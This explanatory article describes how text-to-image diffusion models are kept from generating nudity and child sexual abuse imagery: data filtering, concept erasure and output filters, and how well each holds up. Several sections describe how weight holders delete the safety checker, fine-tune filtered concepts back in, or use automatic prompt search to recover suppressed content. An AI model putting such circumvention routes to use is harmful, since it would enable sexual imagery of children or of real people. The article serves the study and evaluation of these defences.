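# Suppressing nudity and other prohibited content in the weights of diffusion models

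## How a diffusion model makes a picture and where a limit can be built in

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It uses neural networks whose behaviour depends on their weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. The best-known family of these models, Stable Diffusion, first appeared in 2022. Its developers released the weights openly, so anyone can download, run and change them, which is why most research on this subject uses Stable Diffusion.

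These models learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, including pornography. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on more than 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs and chose not to exclude images that the dataset's compilers had marked as potentially inappropriate. The resulting model produces nudity on request, and sometimes when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The same group generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using a neutral two-word prompt that named the country. About 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%.

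Suppression is any measure that makes a model less likely to draw a given kind of content. Researchers call this content a concept, which can be nudity, violence, an artist's style, or the likeness of a real person. Some developers remove images of the concept from the training data (data filtering). Others change a finished model so that it stops drawing the concept (concept erasure, or unlearning). How well these measures work depends heavily on the user's access to the model. A prompt-only user can only send it text, as with a commercial web service, while a weight holder has the parameters and can change them or the code around them.

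### From noise to picture

Training consists of spoiling pictures and predicting the damage. The method in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) adds Gaussian noise, random values drawn from a bell curve, step by step until almost nothing else remains. A computer can skip the intermediate steps, because one formula gives the noisy picture at any step t:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

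Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is the noise, and αₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At αₜ = 0.9 the mixture has 0.95 parts picture to 0.32 parts noise. At αₜ = 0.01 it has 0.1 parts picture to 0.995 parts noise, and a viewer would see only static. The denoiser, the model's main network, receives this mixture together with the step number and the caption, and outputs a prediction of the noise. Training then shifts the weights a little to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real noise, and repeats this with another picture, another step and fresh noise.

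The weights encode nudity as a tendency to predict noise in a way that leaves bare skin once the noise is removed, rather than as a separate entry. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska et al., 2023) therefore treats erasing a concept as a different problem from making a model forget a known training example. A concept may come from a large and unknown part of the training data, so nobody can list the pictures responsible.

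Generation runs the process in reverse. The program starts from pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, and the program subtracts part of that prediction and feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the denoiser. Schramowski and colleagues say this usually takes around 50 rounds.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the data in a digital image describes detail too fine for people to notice, and that a denoiser working on every pixel wastes computation on it. They first trained an image encoder, which shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers called the latent, and an image decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the latent. Shrinking by a factor of 8 turns a picture 512 pixels wide into a grid 64 cells wide.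 The denoiser works only on that grid. The encoder is needed in training, and the decoder turns the final latent into a picture.

Before the first denoising round, the text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a network that other researchers had trained to match pictures with captions.

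The vectors enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Every location in the half-finished picture has a query vector (a row of Q), and every token has a key vector (a row of K) and a value vector (a row of V). Three matrices of learned weights produce the queries, keys and values. The product QKᵀ contains a score for how well each location matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax function turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one. If a location scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "bird", the shares are 88% and 12%, and the location receives the two tokens' value vectors mixed in that proportion. *A-STAR* (2023) plots these shares for a prompt with a cat and a bird, and each word's map lies over the matching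 animal.

A diffusion model can also draw things the prompt doesn't name. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while the self-attention layers, through which parts of a picture influence each other, contributed in both cases. A limit placed in cross-attention should therefore act mainly when the prompt mentions the concept. A limit in the rest of the denoiser can act regardless of wording, but with more risk to other pictures. The narrower limit makes sense for an artist's name, but nudity is harder to limit because it often appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

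### Classifier-free guidance

Left to follow its training, a denoiser tends to fit the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their models drew pictures from a class label, such as a breed of dog, and during training they blanked out the label at random in a fraction of cases, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without. In text-to-image models the caption takes the place of the label, and training drops it at random in the same way. During generation the program computes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

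e = e(∅) + s · (e(c) − e(∅))

In this formula, e(c) is the noise prediction with prompt c, e(∅) is the prediction with an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. Each prediction is a grid of numbers. If the denoiser predicts 0.20 for one cell without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided value at s = 7.5, the scale Gandikota and colleagues used for their images, is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. At s = 1 the guided value would be 0.30, the same as the prediction with the prompt, and at s = 0 it would be 0.20, so the prompt would have no effect.

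Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w) · e(c) − w · e(∅), where w = s − 1. With w = 6.5, the result is 2.25 − 1.30, again 0.95. A "guidance" value quoted in a paper may be either s or w. Raising it improves individual pictures but reduces variety.

Reversing the sign in the formula steers the picture away from a concept. The difference e(c) − e(∅) is the direction in which the words push the picture. If the prediction for the word "nudity" in the same cell is 0.26, its push is 0.06, and subtracting that once from the guided value gives 0.89, which moves the picture slightly away from nudity. Some methods subtract the push at every step of generation, while others train the denoiser until its own predictions already include the subtraction.

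### Five places for a limit

*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts suppression methods by stage: cleaning the dataset, fine-tuning the parameters (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) and correcting the output afterwards. A finer division by component is more useful for working out who can undo which method.

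| Place | What the developer does | What a weight holder can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes images of the concept before training | Nothing to delete; further training is necessary |
| Text encoder | Changes the vectors that certain prompts produce | The limit lasts while the altered encoder stays in use |
| Denoiser weights | Retrains or rewrites part of the finished network | Nothing to delete; someone must change the weights again |
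| Sampling code | Adds a term that steers each step away from the concept | Delete the term |
| Output filter | Checks the finished picture and withholds it | Delete the filter |

A well-known example of the last row is the safety checker that the developers of Stable Diffusion shipped with the first version. It is an image classifier that examines each finished picture and replaces explicit ones with a black image. The checker is a separate program and does not change what the denoiser produces. Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch it off because the code was public, as were the weights. Schramowski and colleagues also tested a public image service built on the model, using examples they knew the checker would withhold, and the service generated them, apparently without restriction.

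Limits in the sampling code are extra calculations that anyone who holds the weights can also remove, so Chen and colleagues judge them potentially unsuitable for open-source release. When a service keeps its weights private, users cannot access the code and so cannot remove a filter or steering term. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer such methods when users cannot remove them, because changing the weights directly can damage abilities that the change was not meant to affect.

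Gandikota and colleagues write that a concept erased from the weights stays erased even for a user who has access to the weights. This is right in that the user cannot simply delete the suppression, since an altered denoiser has no removable part that does the suppressing. The claim does not cover users who train the model further, and erasure does not affect copies of the unaltered model that were already in circulation.

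"Training data" in the table also covers more than one dataset. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually train only the denoiser from scratch and use a ready-made text encoder and image encoder-decoder, each of which had its own training data. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers filtered sexual images out of the denoiser's training set, but the text encoder had learned from data that was not filtered in this way.

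Developers can combine limits. Schramowski and colleagues found that steering the sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, suppressed more prohibited content than either steering or data filtering alone. For uses involving children, they recommend keeping the output filter as well as steering strongly.

### Measuring suppression

Most results in this field rely on a single set of prompts, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). Schramowski and colleagues built it from a public archive of prompts that users had given to Stable Diffusion. They searched the archive with 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, took up to 250 prompts for each keyword, and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. The archive's search function matched the keywords against images rather than the wording of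 the prompts, so a prompt could enter the set without containing a suspicious word. An automatic text-rating service rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic.

Yet 39% of the pictures from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 were inappropriate, at ten images per prompt, with a range from 34% to 52% across the seven categories. Blocking prompts that contain bad words would have missed nearly all of these pictures. Toxic prompts also often produce safe images. Chen and colleagues tested 500 highly toxic prompts from the message board 4chan, and human raters found something unsafe in 23% of the resulting images, compared with 41% for I2P.

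Researchers mostly count nudity with NudeNet, a detector that looks for particular body parts, covered or exposed. It gives each finding a confidence score, and the experimenter chooses the threshold above which a finding counts. A lower threshold catches more nudity but also flags more bare shoulders. The detection rate, the share of generated images in which the detector finds the suppressed content, therefore means little without the threshold and the list of body parts. Gandikota and colleagues count nine classes of exposed parts and state no threshold, while Schramowski and colleagues count only exposed genitalia, so their detection rates are not directly comparable.

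Using their broader definition and one image per I2P prompt, Gandikota and colleagues detected exposed body parts in 796 images (16.9%) from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 (8.9%) from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. After they erased nudity from version 1.4's denoiser, they detected exposed body parts in 134 images (2.8%).

Human labels provide a rough check on NudeNet's counts. Chen and colleagues had three people label a fresh set of 4,703 I2P images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a majority saw nudity in 15.5%, close to NudeNet's 16.9%. The totals can agree even if NudeNet misses some nude images and wrongly flags others, and these errors matter more when nudity is rare. Gandikota and colleagues checked by hand and found that NudeNet often reports male genitalia where there are none. In the seven-category test, Schramowski and colleagues combined NudeNet with Q16,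 a classifier for inappropriate images in general. Under their strongest setting the pair flagged 9% of images, which they estimated was about its false-alarm rate. Below that level, the test could no longer distinguish remaining inappropriate images from classifier errors.

According to Kil and colleagues, NudeNet and Q16 also frequently pass images that have broken down into meaningless noise. A model ruined by safety training would therefore have very few images flagged, so papers report at least two further measures, usually computed using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

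Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures picture quality. A standard image-recognition network converts a large set of generated pictures and a large set of real ones into feature vectors, and FID compares the two clouds of vectors by their means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Identical clouds have an FID of zero, and lower is better. Gandikota and colleagues measured an FID of 14.50 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 13.68 for the version with nudity erased. They suggest that the gain could come from COCO's lack of nudity, since a model that never draws nudity makes images slightly more like COCO's. Erasure is unlikely to have made the model better at drawing ordinary objects. FID is also sensitive to the set-up, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers. Schramowski and colleagues report 18.76 for the strongest setting of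 their steering method, but Gandikota and colleagues got 25.29 when they ran the method themselves.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors in a common space, and the score is their similarity, so higher is better. Gandikota and colleagues report 0.1592 for the original model and 0.1585 after erasure. Real photographs with their own captions scored 0.1561, lower than either, which suggests that differences in the third decimal place mean little. Papers also use different scales by convention. Chen and colleagues report scores in the mid-twenties, and Schramowski and colleagues report a distance, for which lower is better.

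All these numbers measure ordinary use. The recovery rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of tests in which suppressed content reappears under inputs or interventions chosen to bring it back. Results from the two kinds of test can differ greatly. Chen and colleagues use the erasure proportion, the fraction of unsafe images that a method eliminates relative to the original model (for the fall from 796 to 134 it would be 83%). They tested negative prompting, in which the sampling code steers away from a list of unwanted words. It eliminated 83% of the nudity on I2P but only 6% on a set of prompts that an automatic search had assembled to bring nudity back.

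### What "hard to produce" means

Someone who wants a forbidden picture needs only one, and can usually try again. Creţu and colleagues, in a study of training-data filtering, turn this into a measure of difficulty. If each image has probability r of showing the content, the chance of at least one success in n independent images is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The query count is the smallest n that raises this chance to a chosen level, say 95%. At r = 1%, the chance that a single image is harmless is 0.99, and the chance that 299 in a row are harmless is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So 299 images give a 95% chance of at least one success. For small r, the query count at the 95% level is about 3/r. The formula gives the following results when applied to the NudeNet counts above, for a user who draws an I2P prompt at random each time.

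| Model | Detection rate | Images for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16.9% | 17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, filtered data | 8.9% | 33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nudity erased | 2.8% | 104 |

Erasure cut the detection rate to a sixth, so someone trying to get a nude image needs six times as many attempts. Generating an image takes seconds on a graphics processor. At ten seconds each, 104 images take 17 minutes and 299 take 50, so a model with a low detection rate can still produce nudity for someone who keeps trying. The lower rate still helps people who never wanted nudity and now see it far less often, and they may be most of the people who type I2P-like prompts.

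The calculation could err in either direction. It treats r as fixed, but r varies from prompt to prompt, and a determined user will settle on the wording that works best. The relevant r is then the highest one that user can find, which can't be worked out from the average over 4,703 prompts. In the other direction, some of the detector's hits are false alarms, and a user who wants a particular kind or quality of picture may reject most of the correct hits.

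Creţu and colleagues put the requirement in terms of time. Let t₁ be the time it takes to modify the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one image, and Q the query count. A model resists a given approach if

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

where the developer sets t_max, for instance at 20 years. A prompt-only user normally cannot modify anything, so t₁ is zero and everything depends on Q. For that user "hard to produce" means that even the best prompts available need an enormous number of attempts. At ten seconds an image, 20 years comes to about 63 million images, and r would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. No benchmark of this size can establish that. If a model drew all 4,703 I2P prompts without one detection, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of one in 1,570. The operator of a closed service does have a further resource, since it sees the requests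 arrive and can cut off an account long before the count is reached.

Someone who holds the weights faces no such operator, and can either generate many images from the unmodified model or spend t₁ modifying it and then need only a few. Creţu and colleagues would call a model secure against this person if a successful modification took about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Creţu and colleagues estimate that common fine-tuning methods typically finish in less than an hour on a small GPU.

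## Leaving prohibited content out of the training data

Data filtering removes prohibited content before training, while most other limits on a diffusion model act on a network that has already learned the concept. A denoiser trained without pictures of naked bodies has no chance to learn what they look like, so in principle the model has no hidden ability for a prompt to reach. Creţu and colleagues cite other researchers who call filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) add that filtering has a practical benefit for open-weight models, because a user must train the missing content into the model before misusing it.

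The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any training set that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. However, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), not all developers remove even the illegal images, and the training data for early versions of Stable Diffusion contained at least some.

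### Why deleting the illegal pictures is not enough

The recommendation goes beyond illegal pictures because diffusion models can combine things they learned separately. An early example is OpenAI's text-to-image model *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), which could draw a hedgehog using a calculator even though few photographs of such a scene exist.

Prohibited content can come about in the same way. United States law defines child sexual abuse material as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, which joins two concepts. A dataset may contain no illegal image at all and still hold plenty of lawful pictures of each. Creţu and colleagues put this in set notation. Let D be the training set, C′ the concepts that the developer decides to remove, and D_C′ all the pictures that show any of them. The model then trains on

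D \ D_C′

that is, on everything in D that is not in D_C′. If the unwanted concept is a combination of a and b, removing only the pictures that show both leaves a model that knows a and knows b. C′ has to include a or b, and removing either one also removes the combination.

How easily a model fills such a gap depends on what else is in the training data. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained on some combinations of visual properties and tested on others. The number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. A web-scale dataset covers an enormous variety of combinations, so if this result carries over, deleting only the illegal images leaves the kind of gap a model fills most easily, a single missing combination among many that remain.

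The developer must therefore remove either the images of children or the sexual images. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove the images of children, because "under 18" is a clearer line than "sexually explicit", on which people disagree. Their definition of such images includes drawings, statues and pictures that show only part of a body, since a model could learn a child's shape from any of these. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed the sexual images instead.

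### A model trained without people

A developer can avoid the choice by removing all images of people, which rules out nudity, likenesses and children. Nichol and colleagues did this for the small, public version of GLIDE. They labelled several thousand images by whether they showed people, converted them into feature vectors with CLIP, and trained a classifier on the vectors. They then adjusted its threshold until it missed fewer than 1% of the images with people, which also increased false positives. An earlier version had missed people who were poorly lit or partly hidden by objects, and switching to a CLIP network with finer image resolution fixed this. They found no misses in a new batch of 1,024 images. They also used similar classifiers to remove images of violent objects and two hate symbols.

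Testers then tried prompts designed to make the model generate people, and never got a recognisable human. This could have happened even with an imperfect filter. Finding no misses among 1,024 images is compatible, at the 95% level, with a miss rate of one in about 340, and the original dataset had several hundred million images. Hundreds of thousands of pictures of people could therefore have remained without enabling the model to generate a recognisable person. However, the model was small, with 300 million parameters against 3.5 billion in the full GLIDE, and a larger one might learn more from the same remaining pictures.

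The protection weakened when the researchers paired the filtered model with a public CLIP network, trained on unfiltered data, that steered its pictures towards the prompt. The pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP network did about as well with an unrelated public diffusion model, so the missing knowledge probably came from CLIP rather than from the filtered model. Filtering a model's training data therefore doesn't stop someone who has the weights from attaching a component trained on unfiltered data.

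Filtering severely limited the model. It can't draw a harmless crowd or a portrait, and it was worse than an equally small unfiltered model at drawing a "recycling symbol" and an "orange triangle", which the filters had not targeted. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset was the cause. Creţu and colleagues consider a model that can't draw people far less general than any existing commercial or open model, so they ask whether a narrower filter would be enough.

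### Finding the children in a dataset

A narrower filter has a harder task, since it must distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old rather than a person from an object. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic detectors on human-labelled samples from two datasets. One sample contained 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million web images with cleaned-up captions. For the other, the researchers themselves labelled 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a dataset of 34.3 million web images in which software had found a face. The best detectors of each type performed as follows on CC3M.

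| What the detector examines | Children found | False alarms among other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The detector in the last row combines a model that answers questions about pictures with a list of 556 words and symbols that may refer to a child. The question-answering model, given both image and caption, finds 89.8% of the children with 13.0% false alarms. Adding the word list raises detection by four percentage points and false alarms by 22, partly because the list also matches parts of longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

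On LAION-Face, the best combination found 92.4% of children, but it relied on commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400 to process the dataset, so the researchers used their CC3M detector, which found 87.3% on the same dataset.

The filter deleted 27.2% of all pictures in CC3M. Only about 7% of the dataset shows children, so roughly three quarters of the deleted pictures were false alarms. At least 9,800 pictures of children remained in CC3M, and about 519,000 remained in LAION-Face. At the same detection rate, millions would remain in a dataset of billions of images.

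### What the filtered models could still draw

To test how much these leftovers matter, Creţu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1-type denoisers from scratch, one on the full version of each dataset and one on the filtered version. Both models in a pair had the same starting weights, data order and random noise, so any difference between them comes from the filter.

Testing with the prohibited content itself would be illegal, so the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like the prohibited content, it combines a filtered concept (child) with one that remains in the training data (glasses). Human raters, most of them from an online panel, rated from −3 to 3 how confident they were that an image showed a child wearing glasses, and any score above zero counted as a success. The table gives the number of images needed for a 95% chance of at least one success and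 the average age that raters perceived in the successful images.

| Model | Images needed, CC3M | Images needed, LAION-Face | Apparent age, CC3M | Apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, hand-built prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automatic prompt search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | One above baseline | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

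A 95% chance of at least one success in twelve images implies a success rate of about 22% per image. Filtering lowered the raters' confidence by more than two points on the seven-point scale, but a user who can generate an image in seconds will barely notice the time it takes to make twelve.

The children also looked about seven and a half years older on average. Detectors may miss teenagers more often than toddlers, which would leave mostly pictures of older children in the training set. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so looking older in this way does not take an image outside the definition quoted above.

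Fine-tuning that reintroduced the filtered concept undid most of the effect of filtering. The number of images needed returned to normal or one above it. The apparent age stayed about three years above the unfiltered model's once the researchers allowed for differences in style and quality, and raters were still slightly less confident. Filtering also did not significantly affect personalisation, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model what a particular person looks like.

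These filters let some prohibited content through, so the researchers also tested a case of perfect filtering. They used a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the training of Stable Diffusion 1.4 had ended, so no picture of it can have been in the training data. In this small test, prompting never produced the character, even with 20 detailed descriptions tried five times each. But a user with access to the weights could still add the character by fine-tuning, after which 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses.

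Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters give closed models limited protection and open models none. The conclusion about closed models depends on how well glasses stand in for sexual imagery. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and the test covered only images with faces, in which any visible bodies were clothed. Sexual imagery is more complicated and may be harder for a model to combine with a concept it has barely learned. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but can't test sexual imagery directly, because doing so would be a crime. The conclusion about open models is better supported because it also rests on the test with a cartoon character, for which no filter had let images through.

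### Whether a bigger dataset weakens the filter

The researchers expect filtering to work even less well in commercial models, because at a fixed detection rate a bigger dataset leaves more pictures of children behind. Their larger dataset needed fewer attempts, nine compared with twelve. But the datasets also differed in the share of leftover pictures of children, which the researchers estimate at about 2.1% of the filtered LAION-Face and 0.6% of the filtered CC3M. That share, rather than the number of pictures, may explain the difference in attempts.

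Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 8 million images, mostly good-quality pictures from other image generators, and varied how many were unsafe. An automatic classifier labeled images as unsafe based on nine categories, from nudity to weapons. They tested each model with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which aimed at unsafe content.

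| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The datasets in the second and fourth rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the smaller dataset gave clearly worse results. Results for datasets with equal shares of unsafe images differ by less than a percentage point. A filter that catches a fixed fraction of unsafe images should therefore help about as much in a large dataset as in a small one, contrary to what Creţu and colleagues expect. However, the largest dataset tested had 8 million images, and commercial datasets are hundreds of times larger.

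The 16.6% in the first row is more striking. Some unsafe training images may have escaped the classifier, so Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training without the images that at least one of four classifiers had flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the images but lowered the rate of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Training on real web images under the original filter gave 23.1%. When they replaced the text encoder with one that other researchers had trained to ignore unsafe meanings, the rate fell to 9.6%. They attribute much of the remainder to the denoiser assembling unsafe scenes from safe parts.

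They reach this explanation by ruling out others, not by observing it directly, and it is more plausible for some categories than for others. A threatening scene may need only a man, a knife and a frightened face, which all occur in innocent pictures, whereas nudity has its own appearance. Consistent with this, nudity and sexual content followed the unsafe share of the training data more closely than any other category, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relation to it, so filtering seems to work best on content with a distinctive look.

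Under ordinary prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of outputs as unsafe regardless of the training data, which is roughly its error rate. Cleaner training data helped only with prompts meant to elicit unsafe images. Fine-tuning the model trained on the cleanest data on attractive, entirely safe pictures undid part of this benefit, raising its unsafe rate by 8.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that a model that produces more realistic images in general also produces more convincing unsafe ones.

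### What else goes missing

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering. The model trained without flagged images had an FID of 28.1, compared with 27.9 for the unfiltered one. But that filter removed only 1.2% of the images, while the child filter removed more than a quarter.

Even the child filter barely changes general measures of image quality. Creţu and colleagues used CMMD, a newer relative of FID, on four sets of captions and found a significant change in only two cases. They then generated 50 images each for "playground", "mother" and "woman", concepts that often appear with children. Filtering made the LAION-Face model worse at generating playgrounds but not the CC3M model, probably because more than half of CC3M's pictures have no people in them, so the filter left pictures of empty playgrounds in the data. Mothers looked older in both models. The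 LAION-Face model also showed women and mothers more often as paintings or in some other stylised form.

False alarms are only part of the cause. The researchers trained two more models, using filters that raised far fewer. On LAION-Face, the mothers' ages and the women's style returned to normal, but on CC3M, the model trained with the new filter generated fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. Deleting every child from a dataset changes which images of mothers remain, even if the detector makes no mistakes. A larger dataset would leave enough playgrounds to learn from, but Creţu and colleagues expect the bias in how a concept looks to persist at any size.

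### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion comes closest to a natural experiment on what people do with a filtered model once it is public, which laboratory tests can't show. Version 1, trained on unfiltered data, appeared in August 2022. For version 2.0, released that November, its developer Stability AI removed adult content with the filter that came with the LAION-5B dataset. The filter gives each image an estimated probability of being explicit, and the developer picks the cut-off. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports that a cut-off of 0.2, which it describes as conservative, keeps over 90% of LAION-Pop, a selected subset of the same data. Stability AI released the next generation, SDXL, in July 2023, and its technical report on the model gave no details about explicit training images.

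Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions of each model generation on the largest platform for sharing them, using the platform's labels for explicit content. They report the number of explicit versions and the ratio of explicit to non-explicit versions. The last two columns are calculated from these two figures.

| Generation | Explicit versions | Explicit per non-explicit | Non-explicit versions | Explicit share |
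|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 | 33% |
| 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 | 41% |

From 1.x to 2.x, the number of explicit versions fell by a factor of about 200, and the number of non-explicit versions fell by a factor of about 80. Most of the drop in explicit versions therefore reflects how few people modified 2.x for any purpose, and the explicit share only halved.

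The filter may still be responsible, since it may be why people stayed away. Kamachee and colleagues quote users who said that the community abandoned version 2.0 because it could not produce explicit images. But users complained just as much that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Version 2 also had a different text encoder and worked at a higher resolution. Someone who left because a favourite painter's name no longer worked would not have made an explicit version either, and the counts don't distinguish the two motives. Kamachee and colleagues mention architecture and community preferences as possible factors.

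The SDXL row is weaker evidence than it looks because Stability AI did not describe the training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much explicit material it contained. Kamachee and colleagues infer a return to unfiltered training partly from the rise in explicit use, so using unfiltered training to explain that rise is partly circular.

Search counts also have flaws. A modified version that one person tried counts as much as one with a million downloads. The researchers also searched for finished images using three explicit terms and found 128 hits for 2.x, against more than 179,000 for 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL. However, one image can match all three terms, and the platform stops counting at 100,000 results per term. Some of the material is cartoons, which matters if the aim is to estimate the number of fake nude pictures of real people. These flaws make the exact ratios unreliable,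 but none could produce a 200-fold gap by itself.

A model can be popular for making explicit content even when its developer reports filtering the training data. Alibaba's technical report on one of its open-weight video models describes filtering all the training data by explicitness scores, yet Kamachee and colleagues found that the model was among the most popular for explicit video. The filter may have been lax, since Alibaba gave no further details about it, or users may have trained the model on explicit content after its release.

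### Little protection, yet a large drop in use

Creţu and colleagues found that a determined user needs a few extra attempts to get prohibited content from a model trained on filtered data, while on the sharing platform hardly anyone used a filtered model for explicit content. These findings can both be right, because the user in the experiment has one model and keeps trying, whereas people on the platform could choose any model. In late 2022 they could download the unfiltered version 1 for free, so a modest loss of quality in the filtered model was reason enough to stay with version 1. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected about half as much nudity in images from version 2.0 as in those from version 1.4, yet the number of explicit derivatives fell about 200-fold.

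Such a response is plausible where people build on each other's work. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available models set the habits and expectations of everyone who comes later. A base model with few modified versions gives people little to build on, so they make few new ones.

The comparison also measures a shift from one model to another rather than a fall in explicit images. People who ignored version 2 could keep using version 1, and SDXL later had 19,015 explicit versions. If version 1 had never been public, more of them might have fine-tuned version 2. Neither study shows what would happen if every developer filtered its training data.

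The filters also differed. Creţu and colleagues removed only one part of a combination, a child with glasses, that is easy to assemble from a few leftover pictures. Stability AI removed the sexual content itself, the kind of material on which Friedrich and colleagues found filtering most effective. The standard of success differed too. The experiment counted an image as a success if a rater was slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses, whereas people who share explicit images presumably want convincing ones. Creţu and colleagues themselves suggest judging a filter by whether it makes a model useless to offenders, since nobody can show that the model will never produce a prohibited image.

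Fine-tuning defeats the filter, but somebody has to do it, and few people did for version 2. One good modified version would be enough if its maker shared it, so a low count does not prove that the content was hard to get. How much the filter helps then depends on whether the next person can find and run that version. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make fake nude images of others are minors with little technical skill. They compare the situation with online piracy, where, in one review of the evidence, legal sales rose by an estimated 11 to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though anyone who looked a little harder could still find them.

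## Retraining the denoiser to avoid a concept

Further training can steer a finished model away from a concept it has learned, so the developer doesn't have to filter the data and train again from scratch. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, needs only the concept's name and 1,000 small weight updates. It doesn't require a set of images, because the original model generates both the training inputs and the target outputs. Most later methods are variations on this scheme.

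### Training away from a word

ESD starts from a statement about probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model draws picture x, and P(c | x) the probability that x shows the concept c. The new model should draw x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)ⁿ

where n sets the strength. Suppose the original model draws two pictures equally often, and one shows the concept with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At n = 1 the new model would draw the second picture nine times as often as the first, and at n = 3 it would do so 729 times as often.

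Nobody can compute these probabilities for a whole picture, but a denoiser only needs to know how they change when the picture changes slightly. Bayes' rule gives P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and then the gradient (the direction in which a small change to x raises the value fastest) gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − n · [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

P(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture. At any given noise level, each gradient on the right is a noise prediction multiplied by the same negative factor. The factor cancels, which leaves a target for the new model's noise prediction:

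target = e(∅) − n · [e(c) − e(∅)]

The term in brackets is the change the word makes to the denoiser's prediction, the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. When Gandikota and colleagues multiplied this difference by ten and decoded it into an image, the image showed the concept's styles and attributes.

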